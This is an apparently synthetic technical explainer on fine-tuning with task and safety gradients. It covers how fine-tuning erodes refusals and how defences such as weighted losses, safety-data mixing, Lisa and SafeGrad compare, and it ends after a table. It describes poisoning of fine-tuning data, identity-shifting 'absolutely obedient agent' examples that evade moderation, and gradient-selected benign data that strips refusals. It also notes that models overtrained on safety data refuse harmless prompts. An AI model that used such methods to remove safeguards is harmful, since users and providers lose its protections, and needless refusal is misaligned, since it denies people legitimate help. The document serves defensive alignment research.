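# Fine-tuning with a task gradient and a safety gradient: how the two are combined, what the second one costs, and how to make it cheaper

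## Why fine-tuning weakens safety training, and what a training step computes

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller set of examples to make it better at a particular job, such as sorting a company's support messages or solving school mathematics. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous or illegal requests before release, but fine-tuning tends to weaken those refusals, sometimes unintentionally. To counter this, some methods compute two corrections to the model at each training step and combine them. The first is the usual correction, which makes the model better at its new job, and the second is computed from a few harmful prompts paired with safe answers.

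A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Given some text, it returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and it writes by picking one token after another. Training on web text teaches it to continue almost any document, including dangerous ones. Safety training then shifts the probabilities so that the model is likely to refuse a harmful request. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of answers people rated well; direct preference optimisation, which trains directly on pairs of a better and a worse answer; and constitutional AI, where much of the feedback comes from a model applying written principles.

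Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give an example of how fine-tuning can weaken refusals in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. When asked for instructions on robbing a bank, Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers "I can't fulfill that request." They then trained it for 200 steps on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers that contains nothing endorsing bank robbery. After this training, the model opens its reply to the same request with advice on planning the heist.

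### How fine-tuning erodes refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed early on, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, that fine-tuning can weaken safety training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service and Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories from OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies, had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and measured the share of answers with the worst grade. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama, five weight updates on ten examples raised it from 0.3% to 50%, and training on fifty examples raised it to 80%.

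Screening out harmful data is not enough to prevent this. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations without any harmful content, in which the model takes on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent". None of the moderation tools they tried flagged these conversations, yet after fine-tuning on them the share of worst answers reached 87% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72% for Llama. Even without malicious intent, one pass over the Alpaca dataset raised the share from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly, a similar dataset, did somewhat less damage.

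Both models are long out of date, but the effect persists. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight newer chat models on harmless data, in 138 runs. In 84 of those runs, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. The effect depended heavily on the dataset. Across seven of the models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs that used LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning), with a median rise of 22 points, and Dolly did so in 18 of 21. Two narrower datasets, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and the medical exam questions of MedQA, left nearly every model within a few points of where it started. The exception was GSM8K on OLMo-2-13B, with a rise of 23 to 35 points. Runs that differed only in their random seed ended up to 26 points apart, so a single run with little or no rise is weak evidence that a dataset is safe.

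Fine-tuning on very little harmless data can weaken safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, and the share of harmful test prompts that drew an unsafe answer rose from 6% to 75%. This training was harsh, and it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by nearly 14 points. With LoRA, the share of unsafe answers was 2% after 100 examples and 45% after 5,000.

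Qi and colleagues offered two possible causes: the model forgets its safety training, or training for helpfulness pulls against harmlessness. Forgetting now looks unlikely, if it means that the model can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the internal activations of each original model, to separate harmful from harmless requests, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned copies. At the last token of the request, it worked as well as before in all 138 copies. At the last token before the answer begins, the activations for the two kinds of request had moved closer together, especially where refusals had weakened most. Such a classifier shows that the information is present in the model, but does not show whether the model uses it. Guo and colleagues intervened on the activations directly. For each harmful prompt, they copied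 the safe model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned one, which restored 97% of its original leaning towards refusal over compliance. They also found that ten safety examples were enough to undo the damage of 100 Alpaca examples, bringing unsafe answers back to 0%. This is encouraging for any method that relies on a small stock of safety data, since the data would have to repair the link between recognising harmful requests and refusing them, rather than teach either from scratch.

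### The provider, the customer and the safety set

Most papers on two-gradient methods assume the setup described in *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025). A customer uploads training examples to a provider, which owns the model, fine-tunes a copy on those examples, and gives the customer access to it. The provider is responsible for what that copy produces. It cannot tell which of the customer's examples are harmful, but it has a safety set, a small trusted collection of harmful prompts paired with safe answers. *SafeGrad* uses 100 such pairs in its experiments.

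This picture describes the market less well than it used to. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform and no longer admits new users. It will restrict the creation of new jobs from 6 January 2027. Other providers still offer fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service in which customers supply their own data and write their own training loop and loss. Those customers, like anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded open model, would have to choose to add a safety gradient. In these cases, the safety gradient is more useful for preventing accidental damage to safety training than for stopping a customer who wants to remove the model's refusals.

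### What one training step computes

Training repeats one short cycle, often about a thousand times in experiments of this kind.

The trainer first draws a batch, a handful of examples from the data (ten is common here), each a prompt x with a target answer y. The forward pass then runs the batch through the model's layers and yields, at each position of the answer, a probability for every token in the vocabulary. From these the trainer computes the loss, a single number that is lower the better the model's probabilities fit the targets. The standard choice is cross-entropy, which for one example is

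ℓ(θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ),

where θ stands for all the weights and the sum runs over the tokens of the target answer. A target token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The loss of the batch, L(θ), is the average over its examples. Only the probability of the target token enters the formula directly, so cross-entropy on a refusal measures how likely that exact refusal is, word by word.

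Next comes the backward pass, which works back through the layers from the loss and finds, for every trainable weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The list of all these rates of change is the gradient, g = ∇L(θ). For a small change d to the weights,

L(θ + d) ≈ L(θ) + g · d,

and among all changes of the same small length the inner product g · d is largest when d points along g. The gradient is therefore the direction of steepest increase of the loss, and a step in the opposite direction reduces the loss fastest. The backward pass is also the expensive part: as Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, note, it normally costs about twice as much as the forward pass.

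The step ends with the optimiser update, which in its simplest form is θ ← θ − ηg, where η, the learning rate, is a small number such as 0.00001. In practice nearly everyone uses AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Weights with small but steady gradients therefore move about as far as weights with large ones. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Its update does not point exactly opposite to the gradient, so a guarantee proved for plain gradient steps may not hold exactly under AdamW.

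LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a LoRA of rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. The gradient has one entry for each number in B and A, and the optimiser stores averages only for those numbers. Yi and colleagues use rank 8, and Cao and colleagues use rank 16. LoRA reduces the loss of refusals but does not prevent it. After training on the instruction collections that Cao and colleagues used, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests when trained with LoRA, and with 54% to 84% when all its weights were trained.

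A gradient can also carry information that an example's text does not. An example's gradient describes the update the model would make if trained on that example alone. Reddy and colleagues use this to find harmless-looking data that text filters tend to miss but that push a model towards unsafe answers. Bach and colleagues look only at the gradient's length. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on different fifths of Dolly and then attacked it with harmful prompts. Training on the fifth with the longest gradients raised the attack success rate from 2% to 18%, compared with 13% for a random fifth and 6% for the fifth nearest the median length.

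The same authors measure how far a model has drifted from its safe starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two complete probability distributions over the next token:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log (P(v) / Q(v)),

with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when P and Q agree everywhere, and it grows when Q gives little probability to tokens that have a lot of it under P. Some methods use it as the safety loss in place of cross-entropy. P then comes from the reference model, a frozen copy of the safety-trained model from which fine-tuning started, and Q from the model in training. This compares the two models on all the tokens that might come next, where cross-entropy scores one prescribed refusal. It also means obtaining the reference model's outputs.

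An ordinary training step uses no harmful prompts. Its update changes weights that refusals depend on, but the task loss does not measure any damage to refusals. To find out which changes would weaken refusals, the trainer has to draw a second batch from the safety set and run a separate forward and backward pass on it, which produces the safety gradient.

### The usual test

Most papers in this field share one experimental design. Yi and colleagues, for example, build a customer's dataset of 1,000 examples from a benign task and replace a chosen fraction of it, the poison ratio, with harmful prompts and harmful answers. The benign task is SST-2, where the model labels film reviews as positive or negative; AG News, where it sorts news items into four topics; or GSM8K. They train for ten passes over the data in batches of ten, which makes 1,000 steps. They then measure the harmful score, which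 is the share of answers to 1,000 unseen harmful prompts that a separate classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, flags as unsafe, and task accuracy, which is the share of correct answers on unseen examples of the benign task. With no defence and a poison ratio of 10%, their Gemma-3-4B model reached a task accuracy of 94% on SST-2 and a harmful score of 51%. Raising the ratio to 25% added only three points to the harmful score, so the first hundred harmful examples did most of the damage.

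Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, run much the same test on newer models, at poison ratios up to 50%, but they use another classifier and first give every model an extra round of safety training. By their measure, Llama-3.1-8B had a harmful score of 55% as Meta released it and 79% after the extra round, before any poisoned data. A harmful score can therefore be interpreted only alongside the starting score from the same paper. Task accuracy can also mislead. The safety-trained Qwen-3.5-9B answered 98% of their SST-2 questions correctly both before and after undefended fine-tuning, so a defence that blocked all learning would show no loss of accuracy for that model and task. GSM8K is more informative, because undefended fine-tuning raised the safety-trained Llama model's accuracy from 17.5% to 35.5%.

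The design also represents deliberate sabotage better than accidental damage. GSM8K alone hardly affected refusals in most of the models that Cao and colleagues tried. Open-ended instruction data does erode refusals, but none of the usual three tasks includes it. The evidence is less clear for SST-2 and AG News, because Bach and colleagues found that the examples with large gradients in Dolly tend to be questions with very short answers, and both tasks consist of such questions. Still, a good result in the usual test is mainly evidence that a method withstands harmful examples hidden in the data.

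Adding the safety gradient requires an extra forward and backward pass at each training step, which Entesari and Fazlyab report roughly doubles the step's time. A reference model adds further computation.

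## When the task gradient and the safety gradient conflict

Each training step computes a task gradient g and, from a second batch drawn from the safety set, the gradient s of the safety loss S(θ). The two gradients conflict when their inner product g · s is negative.

The sign matters because of what an ordinary task step does to the safety loss. A plain gradient step moves the weights by −ηg, and the first-order approximation from the previous section then gives

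S(θ − ηg) ≈ S(θ) − η g · s.

If g · s is negative, the last term adds to the safety loss, so the step that improves the model at its task also makes the safe answers in the safety set less likely. Likewise, a step that lowers the safety loss raises the task loss. If g · s is positive, the task step also lowers the safety loss.

The approximation leaves out a curvature term, ½η² gᵀHg, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the safety loss S. Halving the learning rate halves the first-order term but quarters the curvature term, so for a small enough step the sign of g · s determines whether the safety loss rises or falls. Near a minimum of the safety loss, however, s is close to zero and the loss curves upwards, so the curvature term can dominate for steps of the size used in practice. The safety loss then rises even if the gradients do not conflict.

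*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the first-order argument to a whole training run. It estimates how much safer the model would have ended up without one example as η times an average inner product between the update that the example causes and the gradient of a safety score. The error in this estimate is of order nη² after n steps. Using the estimate to find and remove harmful examples before training kept attack success rates below 6% in the paper's tests. The inner product therefore helps identify which examples cause damage, at least when some of them are openly harmful.

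Most papers report the cosine, g · s / (‖g‖ ‖s‖), which has the same sign as g · s but lies between −1 and 1. This makes different models easier to compare, but it leaves out the lengths of the gradients. In a plain gradient step, a task gradient ten times as long does ten times as much damage to safety at the same cosine.

### Measured cosines

Yi and colleagues measured the cosine at five poison ratios. The angles in the table follow from their figures.

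| Poison ratio | Cosine | Angle between the gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | 88.9° |
| 25% | −0.05 | 92.9° |
| 50% | −0.09 | 95.2° |
| 75% | −0.13 | 97.5° |
| 100% | −0.16 | 99.2° |

They conclude that harmless data does not conflict with safety and that the conflict grows with the share of harmful data. In a separate run at a poison ratio of 25%, the cosine stayed negative throughout training. The steady fall in the table is roughly what averaging alone would produce. A batch gradient is the mean of its examples' gradients, so if harmful examples oppose the safety gradient and harmless ones do not, the inner product falls linearly as the share of harmful examples grows. Even when all the data is harmful, the two gradients are only nine degrees past perpendicular.

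*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports more conflict. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SST-2, the film review task, produced negative inner products in "a large fraction" of the steps, although the method assumes an ordinary task dataset, not a poisoned one. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the directions of safety and task gradients as "often negatively correlated".

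These findings may be consistent with those of Yi and colleagues, because the average cosine and the number of steps with a negative cosine are different statistics. For example, if the cosine is normally distributed across steps with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05, about a third of the steps will have a negative cosine.

### How the safety loss affects the sign

The two papers also compute the safety gradient from different losses. Gao and colleagues add up three terms. The first is cross-entropy on a fixed refusal. The second is the same cross-entropy after zeroing the 5% of neurons in each layer that best predict a harmful prompt. The third is a KL divergence that keeps the model's outputs similar with and without those neurons. They aim to spread refusal over more of the network, so that an attacker cannot disable it by switching off a few neurons.

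This loss could well produce more conflict. A safety-trained model already refuses most harmful prompts, so the first term starts fairly low. The model has not been trained to refuse without its main safety neurons, so the second term probably starts higher and produces a larger gradient. This trains a new behavior, whereas an ordinary safety gradient preserves an existing one. The safety loss is a plausible explanation for the difference, but nobody has isolated its effect. Gao and colleagues do not report the inner products for the first term alone, and their model and LoRA rank also differ from those of Yi and colleagues.

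A KL loss against the frozen reference model has a peculiarity of its own. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use the fact that this divergence is at its minimum when the two models are identical. At the first step of fine-tuning, its gradient is therefore zero and the cosine is undefined. Close to the reference weights θ₀, the gradient is approximately F(θ − θ₀), where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sharply the model's outputs change as the weights move. After one plain task step, θ − θ₀ equals −ηg. If the next batch has a similar task gradient, the inner product is about

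g · s ≈ −η gᵀFg,

which is never positive. So a KL loss tends to show conflict as soon as training moves the model's outputs on the safety prompts, however harmless the task data. Yi and colleagues use a KL loss in their final method, but they introduce it after the measurements in the table and do not say which loss produced them. The slightly positive cosine for harmless data fits cross-entropy better.

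### Reading a cosine of −0.05

When the cosine between the task gradient and the safety gradient is −0.05, the part of the task gradient that opposes safety is 5% as long as the full gradient. Projection methods subtract that part, which leaves 99.9% of the gradient's length.

A cosine this small can still matter if it persists. Suppose the safety gradient has length 1 and each update has length 0.03. At a cosine of −0.05, one step raises the safety loss by 0.0015, and a thousand such steps raise it by 1.5. If the safety loss is the loss on a single refusal, summed over its tokens, that increase would cut the probability of that exact refusal to 22% of its starting value.

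Whether a cosine of −0.05 is distinguishable from chance depends on the baseline. Springer and colleagues show that a random direction in n dimensions has an expected squared cosine of 1/n with any fixed direction.

Gradients have so many dimensions that even a small cosine between them can be far larger than chance would produce. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares gradients from two sets of insecure code examples, one of them labelled educational, and each gradient has more than 26 million values for a single layer. Two random vectors of that length would typically have a cosine of about 0.0002 in magnitude. A cosine of −0.05 would be about 250 times that size, and the 0.02 that Yi and colleagues treat as no conflict would be about 100 times that size.

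But gradients differ from random vectors because they can share components unrelated to safety, and much of their length may lie in relatively few directions. If only a thousand directions mattered, cosines of 0.03 would often occur by chance. A better comparison is the spread of cosines across many harmless batches on the same model, which Yi and colleagues do not report.

Most of the noise in a task gradient from a small batch, such as ten examples, is perpendicular to the safety gradient, so it lengthens the task gradient and pulls the cosine between the two towards zero. If only a tenth of each gradient's squared length is consistent from batch to batch, a true cosine of −0.5 will be measured as about −0.05. The safety gradient may be less noisy than the task gradient, since *Safety at One Shot* (2026) finds that the gradient of a single safety example closely approximates that of a whole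 batch. Noise can also flip the cosine's sign at any one step, so an average over many steps is much better evidence than a single measurement.

The cosine between the task and safety gradients in a rank-8 LoRA run is not comparable with the cosine in full fine-tuning. If G is the task gradient for a full weight matrix W, the gradients for LoRA's two thin matrices are GAᵀ for B and BᵀG for A. A plain gradient step with learning rate η changes W by approximately −η(GAᵀA + BBᵀG). The inner product of this change with the full safety gradient equals −η times the inner product of the task and safety gradients over the thin matrices, so the sign of the thin-matrix inner product correctly predicts the effect of the step. However, doubling B and halving A changes the cosine without changing the model. The cosine also does not reflect conflict in directions that LoRA cannot currently reach. *ASCENT*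 (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by measuring the effective change to W.

AdamW does not step along the gradient, so the raw gradients can conflict while the actual update leaves the safety loss unchanged, or agree while the update raises it. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) therefore tests the optimiser's output against each gradient, and Hu and colleagues also use that output in their inner product.

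A single cosine for the whole model can also hide local conflict, because agreement in some layers cancels opposition in others. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) computes a separate score for each attention head, one of the small units a model uses to relate tokens to each other. The score, (1 − cosine)/2, runs from 0 when the two gradients point in the same direction to 1 when they point in opposite directions. It ignores the gradients' lengths by design, so the paper uses a second score to measure how much each head matters to safety.

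A persistent cosine of −0.05 between the task and safety gradients can show that small plain gradient steps on the task raise the chosen safety loss at the current weights, but not how many refusals will fail. The safety loss may rise because the model now refuses in different words, and the cosine doesn't reflect the size or number of steps.

### Damage without conflict at any step

Safety damage can build up even when the measured inner product of the task and safety gradients is zero at every step. For example, a safety loss with two weights, S = ½(x² + y²), has contours that are circles around the safest point. A step of length 0.1 at right angles to the gradient has no first-order effect on this loss, but it ends slightly outside the circle where it began, which adds 0.005 to the loss. A thousand such steps add 5.

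Springer and colleagues describe a related problem in which the task gradient starts out perpendicular to the few directions on which safety depends, but can turn towards them as the weights move. Under the paper's assumptions, the distance travelled along these directions grows with the square of training time, and the safety loss grows with the square of that distance. Early damage therefore grows with at least the fourth power of time, which would look like a long period with little damage followed by a sudden failure.

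Springer and colleagues present this as a flaw in all first-order defences, but the argument is much stronger against a safety direction computed once, before training. If steps are small, the total change in the safety loss is close to the sum of −η g · s over all steps. The loss therefore cannot rise much unless g · s becomes negative at some step, and a method that recomputes both gradients at every step would detect this, apart from noise and the curvature term. Springer and colleagues did not measure the turning directly because it required too much computation. They instead tested a simpler score for the overlap between the total weight change and the sensitive directions. The score separated most harmful datasets from harmless ones under full fine-tuning, but did not track harm clearly under LoRA.

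Keeping weight changes perpendicular to a fixed safety direction offers little protection. *AsFT* takes the difference in weights between a safe and an unsafe version of a model as its alignment direction, and finds that changes perpendicular to it quickly destroy safety. This direction is not a gradient, but the result suggests that perpendicular changes are not necessarily harmless.

### Why harmless data can erode refusals

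Harmless data can weaken a model's safety, which is hard to reconcile with its average cosine of 0.02. In the *ASCENT* experiments, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpoisoned tasks without a defence. The attack success rate rose from 24% to 39% after AG News, 34.5% after dialogue summarisation and 29% after GSM8K. On the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, it rose from 25.5% to between 29.5% and 33% across four tasks.

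Part of the explanation is that an average near zero can include a minority of examples with strong conflict. Reddy and colleagues describe an experiment in which He and colleagues (2024) selected 100 harmless examples whose gradients pointed towards those of harmful examples and away from those of safe ones. Fine-tuning on them raised the attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

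Removing such a minority does not solve the problem, however. In *DataShield* (2026), filters removed the riskiest fifth of the Dolly dataset. A Llama 3 model trained on the rest still had an attack success rate of 60% on one benchmark, up from 12.75% before fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues trained only on the 100 Alpaca examples that two gradient-based rankings placed lowest for conflict. Attack success was still 53% to 71%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples.

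Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects the severity of the damage but is not necessary for it. Their evidence supports this if conflict means unusual, high-risk examples, but it does not show that the task gradient's inner product with the safety gradient stayed at or above zero during training. Their first ranking compares each example with the gradient of harmful data, not with a safety gradient, so the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples may still conflict slightly with the safety gradient. They also trained all the weights at a fairly high learning rate, where curvature matters more.

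The safety gradient is also an average, taken over the prompts in the safety set. Entesari and Fazlyab prove that the safety loss can rise slightly on average while the model becomes much less safe on some prompts. If the loss rises by 2 on 5% of the prompts and stays the same on the rest, the average rise is only 0.1. Likewise, the inner product of the two gradients can be near zero when the model is becoming safer on some prompts and its refusals are failing on others. The inner product also contains no information about kinds of harmful request that the safety set leaves out.

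## Adding the two objectives together: weighted losses, mixed data and alternating steps

The simplest way to deal with a conflict between the task and the safety examples is to minimise both losses at once, as a weighted sum:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + ρ L_safety(θ),

where the weight ρ sets how much the safety loss counts. At each step the trainer adds the loss of the safety batch, times ρ, to the loss of the task batch. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so a single backward pass from L produces g + ρs directly, and the trainer never needs g or s on its own. The safety examples still have to pass through the model in both directions, but they can share a batch with the task examples, and there is no second gradient to store.

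### When a weighted sum still lowers the safety loss

A plain gradient step on the weighted sum moves the weights by −η(g + ρs). To first order, the safety loss then changes by

−η(g · s + ρ‖s‖²).

If the gradients agree, both terms in the bracket are positive and the safety loss falls. If they conflict, g · s equals −|cos| ‖g‖ ‖s‖, and the safety loss falls only if

‖g‖ / ‖s‖ < ρ / |cos|.

Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of −0.05 at a poison ratio of 25%. At that cosine and ρ = 1, the task gradient can be up to 20 times as long as the safety gradient before the safety loss starts to rise. At their most negative cosine, −0.16, the limit is about 6 times. The task loss falls as long as ‖g‖/‖s‖ is greater than ρ|cos|, which is 0.05 in the first case. So at a cosine of −0.05, a small step lowers both losses as long as neither gradient is more than 20 times as long as the other.

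That margin is wide, but a safety-trained model can easily exceed it because its safety loss starts low and s tends to be short. As the model fits the safety examples more closely, s shrinks further, the ratio passes the limit and the safety loss begins to rise. This lengthens s again, and the loss tends to settle where ρ‖s‖ balances the part of g that opposes it. A larger ρ lowers the level at which the loss settles, but under a weighted sum, a large enough gain on the task always outweighs some loss of safety. Yi and colleagues report cosines but not gradient lengths, so it is not known how often their runs crossed the limit.

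### Mixing safety examples into the data

A trainer can get much the same effect without changing the training code by shuffling safety examples into the fine-tuning data. If every example counts equally, the average loss over the mixture is proportional to L_task + ρ L_safety, where ρ is the number of safety examples divided by the number of task examples. Adding 100 safety examples to 1,000 task examples gives ρ = 0.1. This weighting holds only on average, because with batches of ten, about 39% of the batches contain no safety examples and produce ordinary task steps.

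Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) popularised the idea in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They added between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions, with safe answers written by GPT-3.5, to 20,000 instructions from Alpaca, and trained early LLaMA and Falcon models on the mixture. A few hundred safety examples, around 3% of the data, made the models much less harmful, with no measurable loss on general benchmarks. With 2,000 safety examples, the LLaMA model became overcautious and refused, or otherwise treated as unsafe, more than half of 50 harmless prompts that only sounded dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?"

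These were base models without safety training, so the safety examples taught them to refuse rather than preserving refusals they had already learned. Models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to…") more often than models trained to refuse the instructions themselves. A model with a low loss on the safety set may therefore still comply with harmful requests phrased differently.

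The choice of safety examples can matter more than their number. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three chat models on seven harmless tasks, adding one safety example for every hundred task examples. These are the attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, averaged over the seven tasks:

| Safety examples added (1%) | From BeaverTails | From Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 20.2% |
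| Random | 59.2% | 7.5% |
| Refusals only, balanced by type of harm | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| Refusals the model most lacked | 13.7% | 4.3% |

Using random examples from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, nearly tripled the attack success rate. BeaverTails contains harmful answers as well as safe ones, and Entesari and Fazlyab draw both their safety set and their poison from it, so careless sampling may add poison. This can't fully explain the result, because even a filtered and balanced sample of refusals left Llama worse off than using no safety data.

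Zhang and colleagues got the best results by choosing the harmful prompts where the model's own answer was least similar to the reference refusal, as measured by the model's internal activations. This makes sense because if the model already gives the reference refusal, the loss on that example is close to zero and it adds almost nothing to the gradient s. Task accuracy generally changed by no more than about two points, whichever examples they used.

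Adding more safety data does not reliably make up for choosing it poorly. In *DataRx*, larger shares of random BeaverTails examples made the models less safe, and the settings that improved safety generally also increased refusals of harmless prompts. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports diminishing safety gains and more unnecessary refusals as the number of safety examples grows.

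One way to reduce unnecessary refusals is to add harmless prompts that look like attacks, with helpful answers, to the training data. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) paired each harmful prompt with one of these, which cut an 8-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on such harmless prompts from 74–84% to 30–51%. But for the version trained on the hardest harmful prompts, attack success on one benchmark rose from 2.1% to 5.1%. In the weighted sum, adding the harmless prompts amounts to changing L_safety so that it penalises unnecessary refusals as well as compliance with harmful requests.

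### Alternating blocks of steps

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, keep the two kinds of data apart and alternate between them. Each cycle starts from the current weights θₜ, trains on the safety set for K₁ steps to reach weights φₜ, and then trains on the task data for K₂ steps to reach θₜ₊₁. The two blocks aim to solve

φₜ = argmin over θ of L_safety(θ) + (μ/2)‖θ − θₜ‖²,

θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of L_task(θ) + (μ/2)‖θ − φₜ‖².

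The squared distance is a proximal term. Its gradient, μ(θ − θₜ) in the safety block and μ(θ − φₜ) in the task block, pulls the weights back towards the point where the block began, in proportion to their distance from it. The paper writes μ as ρ, but it sets the strength of this pull, not the weight on the safety loss. The default schedule is 100 safety steps followed by 900 task steps, with μ = 1. Each step uses only one kind of data, so Lisa never computes both gradients at the same weights, and its measured overhead in the original tests was small.

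Without the pull, and for very small steps, one cycle moves the weights by about −η(K₁s + K₂g), which is a weighted sum with ρ = K₁/K₂, or 1/9 on the default schedule. Over 900 steps, however, the weights can move far enough to change s. Huang and colleagues attribute the weak results of plain alternation to this drift. On a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on SST-2 with 10% poison, the harmful score was 51.6% without a defence and 48.4% with plain alternation at 100/900. Splitting the steps equally reduced it only to 46.0%. Using only safety data gave 34.0%, which is a reasonable estimate of the lowest score this model can reach.

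In the main comparison, adding the pull lowered the score at 100/900 to 40.2%, preventing about two-thirds of the damage, while task accuracy stayed at 95%. An ablation shows where the protection comes from. The figures are averages over five poison ratios from 0% to 30%.

| Method | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48.3% | 95.3% |
| Alternation only | 46.1% | 95.2% |
| Proximal pull only | 32.5% | 87.0% |
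| Both (Lisa) | 39.6% | 94.8% |

The pull without any safety data gave the lowest harmful score because it kept the model close to its safe starting weights, but this also limited what the model could learn. Alternation moves the anchor every cycle, so the weights can move further and the model recovers most of the lost accuracy. Lisa thus protects refusals mainly by restricting how far the weights move, and much less through the safety gradient. On harder tasks, this restriction can reduce accuracy. With GSM8K as the task, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 22.1% to 17.9%, although Mistral-7B's rose from 24.3% to 28.0%.

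### What happens as the poison ratio rises

Yi and colleagues tested both mixing and Lisa on Gemma-3-4B, with 1,000 customer examples based on SST-2 and 100 safety examples. The harmful scores were:

| Poison ratio | No defence | Mixing | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9% | 3.1% | 13.1% |
| 10% | 51.0% | 16.7% | 26.8% |
| 15% | 53.0% | 24.2% | 36.5% |
| 20% | 54.1% | 32.7% | 43.3% |
| 25% | 53.8% | 37.5% | 44.5% |

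Task accuracy stayed near 94% throughout, so a customer or provider who looked only at the task would notice nothing.

Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to conflicting gradients, but the number of examples of each kind also explains much of it. The 100 safety examples outnumber the harmful ones two to one at a poison ratio of 5%, but at 25% there are 250 harmful examples. If each safety example enters the mixture once, ρ is only 0.1, and the limit on the ratio of gradient lengths at a cosine of −0.05 falls from 20 to 2.

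So mixing may fail here because ρ is too small, rather than because adding gradients is a bad way to combine them. SafeGrad, the method proposed in the same paper, projects away conflict between the gradients and also uses ρ = 1. With cross-entropy as its safety loss, it had a harmful score of 11.7% at 20% poison, compared with 32.7% for mixing. The two runs differ in both weight and projection, and the comparison doesn't include a plain weighted sum at ρ = 1, which would separate their effects.

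Lisa may also have been at a disadvantage. In the original experiments, training on 5,000 examples took 20,000 steps, or 20 cycles of the default schedule. Yi and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps. If they kept the default schedule, their model went through only one cycle of 100 safety steps followed by 900 task steps in which only the proximal term protected it.

Entesari and Fazlyab retested Lisa on newer models in runs of 2,000 steps, using the original papers' settings where they applied. The safety-trained Qwen-3.5-4B started with a harmful score of 35.0%. After fine-tuning on SST-2 without a defence, its score was 42.5% at 5% poison and 54.6% at 50% poison. With Lisa, the scores were 39.5% and 48.9%, so Lisa prevented about 40% of the damage at 5% poison and 30% at 50%. Some of these scores varied by several points between seeds, but Lisa's weaker protection at high poison ratios agrees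 with the earlier result.

Neither mixing nor Lisa is consistently safer. Huang and colleagues found Lisa safer than a mixing baseline on Llama-2-7B, by 39.6% to 43.3% on average. Yi and colleagues found mixing safer on Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B, but Lisa safer on Qwen2.5-7B.

### Choosing the safety weight

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent test of a plain weighted sum. It trained two chat models on doctors' answers to patients, many of which were unsafe, and on a safety set of revised answers. Each training example was drawn from the safety set with a fixed probability, and the number of steps was held constant. A probability of 0.75 gives, on average, three safety examples for every task example, or ρ = 3.

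| Share of safety examples | Equivalent ρ | Llama-3.1-8B: safe answers | Llama-3.1-8B: medical score | Qwen3-8B: safe answers | Qwen3-8B: medical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 38.0% | 19.9% | 69.7% | 33.5% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 42.7% | 20.5% | 71.9% | 33.9% |
| 50% | 1 | 55.6% | 21.3% | 78.5% | 34.2% |
| 75% | 3 | 64.2% | 20.1% | 82.6% | 33.2% |
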